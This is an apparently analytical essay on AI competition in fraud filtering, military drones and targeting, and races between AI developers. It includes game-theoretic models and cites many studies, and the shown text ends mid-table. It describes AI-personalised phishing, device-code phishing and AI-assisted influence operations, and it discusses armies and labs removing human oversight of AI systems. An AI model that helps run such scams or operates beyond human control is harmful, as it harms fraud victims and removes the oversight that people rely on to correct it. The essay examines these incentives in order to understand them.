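Sending spam costs almost nothing. An article quoted in *All the Spammers in the World May Only Make $200 Million* gives a price of $20 to $50 per million emails. At the higher price, a spammer who makes $50 on each sale breaks even with one sale per million emails.

Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. The costs included real messages lost in the junk folder and time spent deleting spam. Hern (2012) reports in the New Statesman that email providers also needed more than five times the server capacity they would have needed without spam. In a working paper, Reiley and Rao (2012) calculate that society lost $100 for every $1 of a spammer's profit, about three times the ratio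 for car theft.

Unlike the rivals in Tullock's contest, people with email addresses can't choose to stay out, so their losses can be many times what the spammer earns.

Fraud takes much more money than spam advertising ever earned. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), Americans and others reported losing $20.9 billion to internet crime in 2025, 26 percent more than in 2024 and five times the $4.2 billion of 2020. Complaints rose by only 27 percent over those five years, so the average reported loss rose from about $5,300 to $20,700. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whose figures partly overlap with the FBI's, counted about $16 billion in losses in 2025, also a record. Because many victims never report a fraud, the FTC thinks losses in 2024 could have been as high as $195.9 billion, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams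 in 2025, FTC says*.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to AI. The FBI linked $893 million of the 2025 losses to AI, or about 4 percent. Victims often can't tell whether a person wrote to them, and the FBI acknowledges that the true figure may be higher, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. But losses grew by 57 percent a year from 2020 to 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much effect, and by about 27 percent a year from 2022 to 2025, so the rising total is not evidence that AI has made fraud worse.

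### One round of the race

Email providers train their filters on messages that users mark as spam, which the Conversable Economist blog (2012) describes as a cat-and-mouse game. Once a filter has enough examples of a message, it can block further copies, so spammers have to vary the wording. A language model can write a thousand versions for very little money.

A study by two universities and the security company Barracuda Networks estimated that AI generated about 51 percent of the spam in Barracuda's data by April 2025 (Wang, 2025, *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*). The share was about 14 percent for business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment. Attackers used AI mainly to polish their messages and produce variants. The data included only emails that Barracuda caught, so the shares could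 differ among those that got through.

Other estimates differ widely. According to Expert Insights' *AI-Generated Phishing Surges As Attackers Shift Tactics, Hoxhunt Finds* (2026), the security company Hoxhunt found that for most of 2025 AI wrote less than 5 percent of phishing messages, which impersonate someone trustworthy to obtain passwords or money. The share then jumped sharply at the end of the year. A rival company cites a figure of 83 percent in ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year*. Both companies sell protection against phishing. There is no good estimate for scam text messages. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) analysed examples posted on Reddit but could not separate AI's writing from people's.

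As a message's wording becomes a weaker sign of spam or fraud, defenders rely more on who sent it and how accounts are used. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* reports that attackers now vary their files and messages so much that lists of known threats are less useful. Banks can check whether activity on an account matches the customer's usual behavior, even when the password is correct.

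Attackers respond by using a real user's identity. In device-code phishing, the attacker starts logging in to a genuine service, which issues a short code, and persuades the victim to enter the code on the service's own website. The service then gives the attacker access because the real user has approved the login. The security company Huntress saw these attacks increase by 1,380 percent between the second half of 2025 and the first four months of 2026, according to Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026).

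AI also makes it easy to tailor messages to individual victims. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues tested this on about 7,700 people as part of a university's security training (*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, 2026). Their software searched the web for each email address, summarised what it found and wrote a personal message. Recipients clicked on 3.9 percent of generic emails, 10.0 percent of those personalised by AI and 24.2 percent of those personalised by people.

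The AI's personalisation cost about 3 cents per email. Personalising 1,000 emails therefore costs $30 and gets 61 more clicks than generic emails would, or about 49 cents per extra click. Generic spam at $50 per million is 600 times cheaper to send, so it yields far more clicks per dollar if it gets past the filters. Personalising is profitable when filters stop mass mailings or when one victim is worth a lot of money.

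*Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (Heiding et al., 2026) reports a smaller experiment in which AI did as well as human experts, with 54 percent of recipients clicking in each case. But the experiment divided 101 participants among four kinds of email, so it could easily have missed a gap like the 14 points Czybik and colleagues found.

Defenders can use the same models. The best one that Heiding and colleagues tested detected 97.25 percent of phishing emails without flagging any legitimate ones. *Victim as a Service* (2025) describes a system in which language models pose as victims to keep scammers talking. Safety training made some models refuse to give out fake personal details, and some scammers asked whether they were talking to an AI. The scammers' messages peaked in the afternoon and dropped off at night, which suggests that people were still doing much of the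 work. If so, wasting their time raises the scammers' labor costs, which blocking an automated email does not do.

### Fake journalists and platform moderation

The people who run covert influence campaigns want attention instead of money, and they have to get past the moderators who remove posts and close accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) describes a Russian and an Iranian campaign that used ChatGPT until the company banned their accounts.

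A Russian influence operation ran a supposed think tank in Latin America under an invented leader, Mia Clark, and used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). In one recording, an employee of Bolivia's state water company seemed to warn that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to deny it. An Iranian operation invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets.

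OpenAI rates such campaigns for impact from 1 to 6, and few score above 2. It gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian campaign a 4, as Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*. A China-linked campaign described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI tech and tariffs* scored 1 because it stayed on one platform and hardly anyone responded. These ratings measure how far a story spread, so a 5 doesn't mean many people believed it.

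The two campaigns do not seem to have succeeded because of AI. Local employees, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, wrote most of the think tank's material. The Iranians' articles reached readers because editors accepted them, while the batches of social media comments the Iranians generated with ChatGPT got few likes, views or replies. OpenAI thought the campaigns closely resembled complex operations from before AI, with some of the work made easier.

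Delegating also made the Russians' campaign less secret. Huo (2026) reports in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that they used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses. The updates included pay scales and decisions about hiring and firing, from which OpenAI concluded that the Russians probably controlled the think tank. An attacker can avoid this exposure by running an open model on its own computers, as Czybik and colleagues did in their experiment, so we can't tell from OpenAI's reports how common such campaigns are.

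### Do the gains cancel?

If attackers' and defenders' gains cancelled exactly, the share of attempts that succeed would stay the same. British banks come closest to measuring this. In unauthorised fraud, a criminal uses someone's card or account without permission. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* says banks stopped £1.68 billion of it in 2025, or 70p of every £1 attempted. The year before, they stopped 67p, according to TechRound. The amount stolen this way fell 5 percent to £703 million, as FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms* reports, even though attempts rose about 6 percent.

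But criminals can also persuade customers to send the money themselves, which is known as authorised push payment fraud. Losses from this type of fraud rose by 19 percent to £576 million. The rise of about £92 million was more than twice the fall in unauthorised fraud, so the defenders may have displaced some of the crime instead of preventing it.

| | Change in attempts, 2024 to 2025 | Change in losses |
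|---|---|---|
| UK unauthorised fraud | +6% | −5% |
| UK scams in which the customer pays | +62% | +19% |
| Phishing websites worldwide, and all internet crime reported to the FBI | +1% | +26% |

The 62 percent comes from BioCatch, a fraud-detection company, and covers nine British institutions. If they are typical, the average scam attempt brought in about a quarter less than before, but customers still lost more in total. The last row is a poor comparison, because victims attributed only about 1 percent of the losses reported to the FBI directly to phishing. It does show that growth in phishing sites can't explain the growth in losses. In the second quarter of 2026, APWG, an industry group that tracks phishing, counted 1.07 million attacks, 5 percent fewer than a year earlier.

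British losses to impersonation and "CEO fraud" fell to record lows in 2025, although people had expected cloned voices to help criminals pose as bank staff or company bosses. Losses to purchase, investment and romance scams were the highest on record. AI may help with these scams, since they often require weeks of conversation, but the totals don't separate its effect from that of better bank checks or cheaper online advertising.

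Ordinary people bear only part of the losses. British banks fully refund victims in more than 98 percent of unauthorised cases, according to FF News. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* reports that victims who made the payment themselves got back 61 percent of the money. That left them about £222 million short. Banks also spend money on staff and software, so the £1.68 billion in fraud they stopped is not a net saving.

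### Why defenders carry on

Unions and employers could agree to keep lawyers out of minor grievances, but a bank can't agree with anonymous criminals that both sides will stop using AI. If the bank stopped, the criminals would keep using it.

Suppose attackers send a million fraudulent emails a day and a filter misses 3 percent of them. AI lets the attackers send twice as many, and a better filter halves the share it misses. The number of fraudulent emails that reach people each day is then:

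| | Old filter | AI filter |
|---|---|---|
| **Attackers without AI** | 30,000 | 15,000 |
| **Attackers with AI** | 60,000 | 30,000 |

Once both sides have AI, the new filter halves the number of fraudulent emails people would otherwise receive, even though the total is the same as before. The filter is worth having if the harm from the extra 30,000 frauds a day would exceed its cost plus any oversight loss. Rao and Reiley make the same point about spam, which would have cost much more than $20 billion if firms hadn't invested in blocking it.

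The main oversight loss here is the harm to people whom the system wrongly blocks. If a filter wrongly blocked just one legitimate email in 10,000, a provider that handles 10 million of them a day would lose 1,000. Filters can also obstruct other defenders, and APWG reports that email systems sometimes stop users from forwarding phishing messages to it. Its count of phishing email campaigns fell from 81,710 in the third quarter of 2025 to 35,583 in the first quarter of 2026, so someone relying on that count could have thought the problem was shrinking.

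Social media platforms make similar mistakes when they remove posts and accounts. In the second quarter of 2020, when the pandemic kept many of its human reviewers at home, YouTube relied more on automated systems and removed about 11 million videos, roughly double the usual number. It restored about 160,000 of them after appeals. Half of all appeals succeeded, up from less than 25% in the previous quarter. Many people never appeal, so the number of wrongful removals was probably higher. Advertisers and shopkeepers who lose an account can also lose their income. If AI also decides the appeal, it may repeat the original mistake.

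Platforms can choose where to accept this risk. In January 2025 Meta estimated that one or two of every ten of its removals may have been mistakes. It decided to end automatic scanning for less serious violations but keep it for fraud, terrorism and child abuse. Its reasoning fits the payoff table, since the risk of wrongly deleting a post is easier to justify for preventing theft than for preventing insults.

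Some of one defender's gain may still be another's loss, because a fraudster who can't get past one bank can try the next. Sharing information avoids this. When UK Finance and a large platform shared what they knew, the platform detected 30 percent more fraudulent adverts. Two-thirds of British push payment scams start online, but only banks must reimburse the victims, so platforms have less reason than banks to pay for better checks.

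Rao and Reiley also wanted to raise spammers' costs, for example by cutting off the companies that process their payments. Replacing a payment processor is harder for a spammer than rewording an email, which takes seconds.

People can also stop scams that automated checks miss. Staff in British bank branches learn to spot customers who may be acting under a fraudster's influence, and to call the police. In April 2025, two customers who had already paid a roofing company £16,000 came in to withdraw another £15,000 while the roofers waited outside in a van. The customers were authorising the payment themselves, so they would have passed an identity check. Staff made about 12,000 such calls in 2025 and prevented £58.8 million in losses, or nearly £4,900 per call.

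## Armed forces, and competitors who care about relative gains

A bank that improves its fraud checks threatens only criminals, but a state that improves its defences often makes its neighbours less safe, because military strength matters only by comparison. A country with 500 tanks is fairly secure beside a neighbour with 100, but not beside one with 2,000. If both countries double their tanks, neither is any stronger against the other.

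### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes the dilemma in its title: many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure, even if it has no wish to attack them. Households seldom face this problem, since bars on a window worry only burglars. But Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and the same navy could raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies. When Germany started building a powerful navy before the First World War, Britain objected that the German navy could only be meant to attack it.

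Jervis quotes a British army memo from 1903 that closely resembles the builders' payoff table. Britain and Russia were each considering a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage, and if only Russia did, Russia would gain an offensive one. If both did, the advantages would cancel and Britain would have "spent a good deal of money and be no better off". The memo's author, W. G. Nicholson, still favoured building. Jervis points out that Nicholson never mentioned the fourth possibility, that neither country would build and both would keep their money.

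Fear of falling behind is enough to start such a race. Suppose two armies are deciding whether to let AI attack targets without a person's approval, and for each the new value *g* is 2, the transfer *s* is 5 and the oversight loss *L* is 9. Delegating first would leave an army 2 worse off, so neither has a reason to start. Now suppose an army that falls behind loses 11 instead of 5, because a weaker country might be invaded. If its rival has delegated, an army then loses 7 by following and 11 by holding back. Each will delegate if it thinks the chance of the other doing so is more than one in three.

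Jervis argues that states can wait to react when falling behind would not ruin them. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could ignore small changes in Europe because it was an island, while Austria had strong neighbours and had to react early. Waiting is harder with AI than with railways, because an army usually can't see whether a person still approves what its enemy's weapons do, whereas Russia could have seen a British railway.

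### The relative-payoff weight

So far each army has cared only about its own payoff. An army may also count its rival's loss as a gain. The relative-payoff weight, *λ*, is how much it values a rival's loss compared with an equal gain of its own, so it scores each outcome as its own payoff minus *λ* times the rival's. (A firm that hopes to drive a competitor out of business has a positive *λ* too, though its customers may benefit.)

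Delegating changes an army's own payoff by *g* + *s* − *L* and lowers the rival's by *s*, whether or not the rival has delegated. An army therefore delegates whenever

*L* < *g* + (1 + *λ*)*s*.

With the same figures as before, but the loss from falling behind set back to 5, the right-hand side is 7 when *λ* is zero. This is less than the oversight loss of 9, so neither army delegates. If *λ* is above 0.4, both delegate, and each ends up 7 worse off than if neither had.

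| *λ* | Largest *L* an army accepts | Gain from delegating, by its own score | Shared loss of 7, by its own score | Weight on the next round needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | −2 | 7 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 9 | 0 | 4.2 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.26 |
| 0.8 | 11 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 12 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The last column assumes, as with the builders, that each side holds back until the other delegates and then delegates for good.

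As *λ* rises, the armies become more willing to delegate and less able to notice the harm. At *λ* = 1, each subtracts the rival's loss of 7 from its own and gets zero, the same score as if neither had delegated, so both would see no value in an agreement to stop. Because their scores always add up to zero, no agreement can raise both.

A weight of 1 is implausible as a full description of what a government wants, because it would count a war that ruined both countries equally as no loss. The United States and the Soviet Union also signed several arms control treaties, which they would not have done at *λ* = 1 unless each thought it was gaining more than the other. But much smaller weights are enough to make both armies delegate.

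In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) use a similar weight to model countries racing to build the most capable AI. They define a country's security as its own AI capability minus *ψ* times its rival's, where *ψ* is a "rivalry coefficient". They assume that making AI safer slows its progress, and conclude that each country will cut safety to the minimum, which they call a prisoner's dilemma.

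Their formula doesn't quite support this, because it has no term for the harm done by reducing safety. A country would cut safety even if *ψ* were zero, since its own capability would rise. If both countries' capability rises by 10, the security of each changes by 10(1 − *ψ*), which is a loss only if *ψ* is above 1. The argument works if a loss from weaker oversight is subtracted from each country's security. With *ψ* at 0.5, both countries cut safety and end up worse off whenever that loss is between 5 and 10.

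### Do states care about relative gains?

Scholars of international relations have debated for decades whether states care about each other's gains. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, argues that all states are "defensive positionalists", meaning they fear that a partner who gains more from cooperation today could use the difference against them later. He doesn't claim that they enjoy harming others or that all of them want to be first.

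One of Grieco's examples is Norway, which opposed Scandinavian trade cooperation through the 1950s and most of the 1960s. It dropped its opposition as it became less worried about getting a satisfactory share of the gains compared with Sweden. Yet Grieco also says scholars regard Norway and Sweden as certain not to fight each other. Norway may simply have wanted more for itself, and bargaining for a bigger share can look just like fearing the other side's gain.

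Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, examines the formula Grieco proposed, in which a state values an outcome at

own payoff − *k* × (partner's payoff − own payoff).

In Lieshout's example, a state expects 25 from an agreement and its partner expects 60. If Grieco's *k* is 0.7, the state values the agreement at 0.5 and accepts it. At 0.8 it would refuse. A given *k* corresponds to a *λ* of *k*/(1 + *k*), so the two armies' tipping point of *λ* = 0.4 is equivalent to a *k* of two-thirds. However large *k* becomes, *λ* never reaches 1, so the state always counts some of the shared loss. Lieshout objects that the formula leaves out what happens if the state refuses. A country facing destruction by a common enemy will accept an ally who gains far more from the alliance than it does.

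Grieco's opponents thought the concern about relative gains was narrower. According to Grieco, Robert Keohane limited it to positional goods such as status, and Charles Lipson limited it to relations involving security. Lipson's version still covers armed forces, so his disagreement with Grieco matters more for trade than for weapons.

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, agrees that concern for relative gains obstructs cooperation between two states, but argues that it matters much less when there are more. Suppose an army takes its transfer of 5 equally from several rivals and cares about their average payoff. With two rivals, the average falls by 2.5, and the army delegates only if *λ* is above 0.8. With three, *λ* would have to be above 1.2.

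This result depends on averaging the rivals' losses. The tipping point stays at 0.4 however many rivals there are if the army adds up their losses instead, or if it fears one rival and takes the whole transfer from it. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, also disputes Snidal's conclusion, which he thinks rests on two inaccurate assumptions. In the exchange *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco complains that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument instead of confronting it.

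In 1991, Robert Powell offered an explanation for the concern about relative gains. In his model, states want only to do well themselves, but a state that falls behind may be attacked. Cooperation breaks down when fighting would harm an attacker so little that an attack is a real prospect, and becomes possible again when fighting would do too much harm.

Suppose a country's chance of being attacked rises by 1 percentage point for each unit it falls behind and drops by the same amount for each unit it leads, and that it would lose 100 if attacked. A one-unit gap then changes its expected loss by 1, so *k* is 1 and *λ* is 0.5, and both armies in the earlier example delegate. If better defences halved the effect of a gap on the chance of an attack, *λ* would fall to 0.33 and neither army would delegate. Governments can therefore reduce the pressure to delegate by making attacks less likely to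 succeed, without anyone becoming less selfish. Grieco thought Powell's model was constructive, but said it left out other reasons why states care about relative gains.

### Drones and jamming

Both armies in the war in Ukraine are delegating to AI. In *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, Kakissis (2026) reports that Russia and Ukraine both use AI-powered drones, and that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

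The main reason is jamming. Pilots usually steer attack drones by radio, and the enemy can drown out the signal. In *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, Valle (2026) reported in June that people still flew the drones by hand, but that neural networks let the drones recognise objects and steer the last stretch to the target. According to УНН's *Без GPS и постоянной связи* (2026), AI also helps drones and missiles navigate and correct their course during jamming.

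Some drones may no longer need a pilot. Litnarovych (2026), in *Russia’s Cheap Molniya Drone Is Learning to Strike Without Being Steered*, describes a Russian drone that hit a Ukrainian facility and had a camera and a computer but no control antenna, so nobody could have called it back. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, expects navigation, the choice of target and the attack itself to become fully autonomous. This is only one wreck, described by an adviser to one side, and the drone may just have been flying to a place that someone had chosen beforehand.

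In most of the earlier cases, human oversight was at risk because it took time or money. Here the enemy attacks it directly, by jamming the radio link that lets a person control the drone. Suppose piloted drones hit their targets 8 times in 10 without jamming and 4 times in 10 with it, while autonomous drones hit 7 times in 10 either way. An army would keep its pilots if the enemy had no jammers, but switch to autonomous drones if it did. By using jammers, each army therefore gives the other a reason to remove human control.

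Once both armies have switched, neither has an advantage, but each loses more to the other because 7 drones in 10 get through instead of 4. When a drone destroys a truck, one army loses it and the other doesn't gain it, unlike a building job, which still gets done when one builder takes it from another. Both armies can therefore end up worse off, even before counting any oversight loss.

The race may also continue in another form. In LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), Maksym Savanevskyi explains why jamming may be losing its effect and discusses decoy targets, which exploit the software's mistakes instead of the radio link. Armies also have their own reasons to keep some control, since a drone that nobody can recall may attack its own side. Valle notes that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable militarily.

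### AI in the choice of targets

Armies also use AI to find targets. The US military began doing so with Project Maven. Such a system can save staff hours of searching, but it can also suggest more targets than they have time to check. If ten officers each spend ten hours a day reviewing suggestions, they can give each of 100 targets an hour of one officer's time. If AI raises the number to 1,000, each target gets six minutes. An army that insisted on the full hour could act on only a tenth of the suggestions, and might fall behind an enemy that didn't.

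Critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Armies seldom publish how long their officers spend on each target or how many suggestions they reject, so the claim that review has become shorter is plausible but poorly documented. There is much better evidence that both sides in Ukraine have put AI into their drones.

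A shorter review is also not always worse. Six minutes may be enough if the software has already gathered the relevant images. A better test than review time would be to slip known mistakes into the software's suggestions and count how many the officers catch.

### Soldiers and civilians spared

One objection to the cancellation argument is that military AI can save lives. An army that uses robots instead of drivers to carry supplies to the front saves drivers' lives whether or not its enemy does the same. This is new value, so it doesn't cancel. With *g* at 10 instead of 2 and an oversight loss of 9, each army gains 1 when both delegate.

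Some of this gain may disappear, as savings do in the contest model, because an army that risks fewer soldiers in each attack may attack more often.

Part of the gain from greater accuracy is new value, and part is a transfer from the enemy. An army that hits the intended truck more often gains an advantage, which cancels once the enemy's weapons are equally accurate. Civilians still benefit after that, because each strike is less likely to hit the house next door. But total civilian deaths also depend on the number of strikes. If AI halves the civilian deaths per strike and an army carries out three times as many strikes, 50 percent more civilians die.

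*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) analysed early American experiments with military AI in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased after the AI was introduced. Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), from the same investigation, adds that there is no evidence the AI made targeting more accurate. The increase alone doesn't show that AI was to blame, since the military may also have carried out more strikes or relaxed its rules for approving them. Today's systems may also be more accurate than these early ones. Still, people who defend AI targeting as more humane need to show that fewer civilians die, and the evidence from Somalia doesn't show this.

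### Whether giving up oversight buys security

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that countries gain no security by abandoning AI safety rules to get ahead of their rivals. The article is about AI regulation in general, but its argument also bears on armed forces. Abiri says that abandoning the rules makes sense only if the lead lasts, the rules slow progress, and racing ahead without them makes the country safer.

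Against the first, Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. Against the second, he argues that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty, and that environmental standards helped create the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. Against the third, he argues that deregulation would give adversaries tools for information warfare, spread the ability to make biological weapons, and eventually lead countries to deploy AI they can't control.

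If rivals catch up within months, the transfer is brief, which supports the claim that gains from delegation cancel. But this doesn't mean one country should hold back alone, because a few months' advantage could decide a military campaign, and a country that holds back still bears the transfer while its rival is ahead. Abiri concludes that the only way to win is not to play, but for a single country this is good advice only if *L* is greater than *g* + (1 + *λ*)*s*.

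The second point doesn't always hold for weapons, because some checks clearly do put an army at a disadvantage. If oversight didn't slow an army down, giving it up would bring no advantage and there would be no dilemma. But much of the research Abiri cites on this point concerns environmental rules, where car makers have years to adapt to a new standard, while a pilot whose drone is being jammed has seconds to react.

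Other checks help an army win. Testing may reveal that a drone attacks its own side's vehicles, for example, and an army that skips the test gives its enemy an advantage. An army that cares about relative gains has even more reason to prevent such failures, because it counts both its own loss and the enemy's gain. It has no extra reason to prevent failures that kill civilians or start a war neither side wants, so competition is most likely to weaken the checks against those failures.

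## AI developers: why those behind take more risk

Unlike the rival armies in the earlier examples, companies racing to build the most capable AI usually don't start level, and a company's position may affect how carefully it works. If everything goes as expected, a company that is well ahead will probably win, so one that is well behind has a reason to gamble. It could do so by handing research to AI systems and acting on the results without checking them closely.

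### Why a competitor who is behind gambles

A tournament is a competition with prizes that are fixed in advance and go to competitors by rank, such as a promotion for the best of several managers. Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen analysed tournaments in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1981). In a simple version of their model, two equally able workers compete, and each one's output is effort plus luck. The difference between their luck follows a bell curve with a spread (standard deviation) of *σ*. One more unit of effort then raises a worker's chance of winning by about 0.4/*σ*, so each works harder until

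0.4 × (first prize − second prize) / *σ* = the cost of one more unit of effort.

Effort therefore depends on the gap between the prizes and on how much luck matters, which *σ* measures. Raising both prizes by the same amount doesn't change effort. Suppose the gap is worth 5 and an effort of *e* costs *e*²/2, so that each unit costs more than the last. Each worker's effort is then about 2 if *σ* is 1, but only about 0.7 if *σ* is 3.

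Suppose one competitor is two units behind and can choose how much to leave to luck. It overtakes the leader only if it is luckier by more than two units. Its chance of overtaking is 2.3 percent if the spread is 1 and 25 percent if the spread is 3. The leader prefers the small spread, because the large one cuts its chance of staying ahead from about 98 percent to 75 percent.

The competitor that is behind would even accept worse results on average to get the wider spread. With a spread of 3, it could fall six units behind and still have a 2.3 percent chance, so any gamble that lowers its average result by less than four units is worth taking. A competitor half a unit behind would accept a drop of at most one unit, and a competitor who is level would accept none. The builders in the first section delegated only if they gained from it on average, but a competitor far behind may delegate even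 if doing so makes its work worse on average, as long as a very good result becomes more likely. For example, a company might let AI systems run a thousand experiments and build on the results without checking them. It could find a better training method months before its rivals, or spend those months pursuing a result that came from a bug.

A leader can sometimes protect itself by making the same bet as its rival, since both then succeed or fail together. Nieken and Sliwka (2010) studied two-person tournaments in theory and in the laboratory, and found that risk-taking depended on how closely the outcomes of the two gambles were linked and on the size of the lead.

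This reasoning also assumes that losing badly is no worse than losing narrowly. A company that could go bankrupt, or face prosecution after an accident, has more to lose than its place in the race.

### Fund managers, weightlifters and a laboratory race

Mutual fund managers compete in something like an annual tournament, because investors put much of their new money into the funds with the best results. Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, studied 334 growth funds between 1976 and 1991. Funds that were behind at mid-year increased the volatility of their returns over the rest of the year more than funds that were ahead.

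Busse (2001) repeated the test with daily returns instead of monthly ones, and the effect disappeared. He traced the earlier result to a bias in volatility estimates made from only a few monthly returns. Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2009) found that managers who were behind took more risk when their jobs were fairly safe and less when they were likely to be fired. Being behind can therefore make people take more risk or less, depending on how failure would affect them.

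Risk is easier to observe in weightlifting, because competitors must announce the weight they will attempt. Genakos and Pagliero (2012) found that lifters just behind the leaders took the most risk, while those further down took less. This doesn't fit the arithmetic above, in which the competitor furthest behind has the most to gain from a gamble. Lifters far down the ranking may be trying to protect a modest place rather than win.

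Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran the closest experiment to an AI race, reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired 338 people, who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved them one step forward, while unsafe development moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice also raised the chance that a participant who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent.

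The experimenters registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. People did not choose the unsafe option less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent instead of 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The finding in the paper's title comes from a later, exploratory analysis. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was ahead reduced that player's odds of an unsafe choice by about 26 percent in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048). In another version, the effect was slightly smaller and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.113). Winners also made more unsafe choices on average than losers, since those choices moved them forward faster.

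The opponent's behaviour was a better predictor. Participants' odds of choosing the unsafe option were almost twice as high after an opponent had chosen it. This supports the cancellation argument's claim that rivals follow, whoever is ahead. But the setback harmed only the participant who had taken the risk, whereas a serious AI accident could harm everyone.

### What the race models predict about a lead

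*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the first formal models of such a race. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner's safety is 0.7, it has a 70 percent chance of succeeding and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. A team's own success is worth 1 to it, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*. The "enmity" *e* measures how much the team minds losing, much like the weight on rivals' losses in the previous section.

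Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader's exceeds the other's by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the team behind can match its score only by choosing *s* − *Δ*. It would then expect about *s* − *Δ* from winning, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* from letting the leader win. The leader can safely raise *s* until these are equal, which happens at

*s* = *Δ*/*e*.

With an enmity of 0.6, the results are:

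| Lead (*Δ*) | Leader's safety | Safety of the team behind | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 83% |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0% |

In this model, the team behind is always less careful than the leader. It never wins, so it causes no disasters directly, but it forces the leader to cut safety too. A close race is therefore more dangerous than one in which a reckless team is far behind.

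The result changes if each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then cut safety most, because they are the least likely to win otherwise. Strong teams are more careful, so the danger comes from races in which every team is weak. If two teams have capabilities anywhere from 0 to 2 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 42 percent when each knows both capabilities, 33 percent when each knows only its own, and zero when neither knows either.

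In these calculations the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, using a number *m* for how decisive the race is, meaning how reliably the higher score wins. A state with a lead of 0.3 in the final score wins 57 percent of the time when *m* is 1 and 86 percent of the time when *m* is 6. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting safety is more likely to change who wins. In the paper's main example, letting states see each other's capability adds to the danger only if *m* is above about 6. Below that, it reduces the danger, because states that discover they are far apart compete less.

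Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's technology, not only the winner's, can cause a disaster. These races are more dangerous because each state has a reason to leave safety to the other. This version probably describes AI companies better, because companies in second and third place release their systems too.

A state that wrongly believes it is behind can act like a laggard. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues use this case to show that a state can provoke a rival by exaggerating its own strength. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall,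 Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Such mistakes are therefore easy to make about AI.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, examine the number of competitors instead of the size of a lead. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most intellectual work at least as well as people. When more firms compete, each puts a larger share into speed, and disaster becomes more likely. Beyond a certain number, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would also hit firms that stayed out, so they may as well take part.

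An invented example shows how this can happen. Two firms could build AGI. Success is worth 5 to whichever gets there first, and there is a 10 percent chance of a disaster that costs each firm 100, whether one firm builds or both do. The average payoffs, the first firm's before the second's, are:

| | Second firm stays out | Second firm builds |
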